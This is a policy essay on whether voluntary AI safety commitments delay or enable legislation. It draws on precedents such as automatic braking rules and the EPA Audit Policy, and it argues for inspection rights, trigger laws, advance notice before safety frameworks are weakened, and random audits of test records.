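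### Do promises prepare a law or forestall it?

Voluntary commitments might help legislators by showing which rules are practical, and the signatories of the Joint Commitment left open the possibility of turning theirs into law. AI executives offered at the 2026 G7 summit to share some oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and the resulting standards are enforceable.

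Some voluntary promises have later become law. AI developers promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California made this a legal duty for the largest developers. Carmakers promised automatic braking in 2016, and a demanding federal rule followed in 2024.

The same history also supports the view that promises forestall laws. The car safety regulator at first cited the carmakers' promise as a reason not to write a rule. The experiments in which modest voluntary programs weakened support for strict regulation are further evidence for this view. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse, but such a measure can last a long time if it makes the problem look less urgent.

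A promise can therefore delay a law and later make a better one possible. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime. During the eight-year delay for brakes, carmakers had time to install them in most new cars, and regulators gained experience with the technology. AI companies release new models every few months, so a similar delay would leave many generations of models under voluntary rules.

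The Next Web reports that AI executives who had supported deregulation now want a formal federal framework, but this doesn't settle the matter. Some may want a strict law that also binds their rivals, while others may want a mild one that protects them from unpredictable officials and from the states. Their lobbying on a specific bill would be better evidence than general calls for regulation, particularly their position on whether the bill should let a regulator examine unreleased models.

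### Inspection rights before heavier penalties

A government that wants to strengthen these promises could raise the penalties for breaking them or make breaches easier to detect. The two are interchangeable for a company that looks only at the expected cost of a breach.

Several findings suggest that detection matters more than punishment. Among firms that used the EPA's Audit Policy, the largest improvements came in heavily inspected industries, while explicit threats of punishment showed no clear benefit. Under the policy's terms, a higher chance of detection gave companies more reason to report their violations, but a larger fine did not. Inspectors can also learn things that fines would not reveal, just as METR learned more about Anthropic's monitoring from unpublished examples than it could have from public documents.

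Inspection isn't enough if the penalty is trivial, so California may need larger penalties as well as inspectors. The European Union can already impose large fines, so it more urgently needs to see what companies do before releasing a model. In either place, inspectors would need to see test records and speak privately with staff, since the published documents omit much of what matters.

### A duty to keep one's published framework

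Han and colleagues' model supports the principle behind California's law, because it punishes companies only for breaking their word.

But real developers can respond to the law by promising less, which the model doesn't allow. Responsible Care shows why this matters, because stricter enforcement of its codes would not have guaranteed cleaner air.

Legislators could reduce this danger by listing what every framework must contain, such as the tests a company will run, the results that would make it stop, and who can overrule the safety team. They could also require companies to announce any weakening of a framework some months before it takes effect. California lets them wait until 30 days afterward. Advance notice would prevent a company from dropping a safeguard in the same week the safeguard would have delayed a release. It would also slow the company's response to new evidence, so the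 law would need an exception for changes that make a framework stricter.

### A law that takes effect if companies miss their targets

Legislators could pass a law now that applies only to companies that miss a stated target. The threat would then remain after companies signed the promise, even if politicians lost interest. The European carmakers' agreement of 1998 had no such provision. The bargaining models also suggest that companies would accept more demanding targets if they were more certain that a law would follow.

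The law should apply to each company separately, to prevent free riding. If one developer's failure triggered rules for everyone, a careful company could keep every promise and still face the same rules as a careless one.

Choosing the target is harder. The 33/50 program could ask for a 50 percent cut in chemical releases because they are measured in pounds, but there is no comparable measure of a model's danger. Legislators could instead require a step that is easy to verify, such as having an independent auditor finish its work and send the findings to a regulator by a certain date. This would fill a gap in the Joint Commitment, which has no deadline for completing an audit. Such a target has the same weakness as ISO 14001, because a company can complete an audit and still run dangerous experiments.

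A target based on a safety test would come closer to what matters, but companies would train their models to pass the test, as carmakers designed cars for laboratory tests. Regulators could make this harder by changing the tests and keeping some of them secret. They would still have to revise the target as models improved, which would give companies repeated chances to lobby for a weaker one.

### Continued checks on companies that report problems

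A company that reports a failure should pay a smaller penalty than one that hides it. A discount like the Audit Policy's would give developers less reason to fear that their own reports will count against them, as OpenAI's have in California.

A company that reports its own violation should get a lower penalty, but not fewer inspections. Most violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy concerned paperwork, and those with poor records showed no clear improvement afterward. If regulators reward a report with fewer inspections, a company could disclose a minor incident to keep inspectors away from a major one.

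Continued checks would also help regulators interpret the reports. A developer that reports 80 incidents may be more reckless than one that reports two, or it may have better monitoring. Inspectors could find out by examining a random sample of test records at both companies and counting the incidents each had missed. Random selection would matter because a company that can predict which records an inspector will open has less reason to be careful with the rest.
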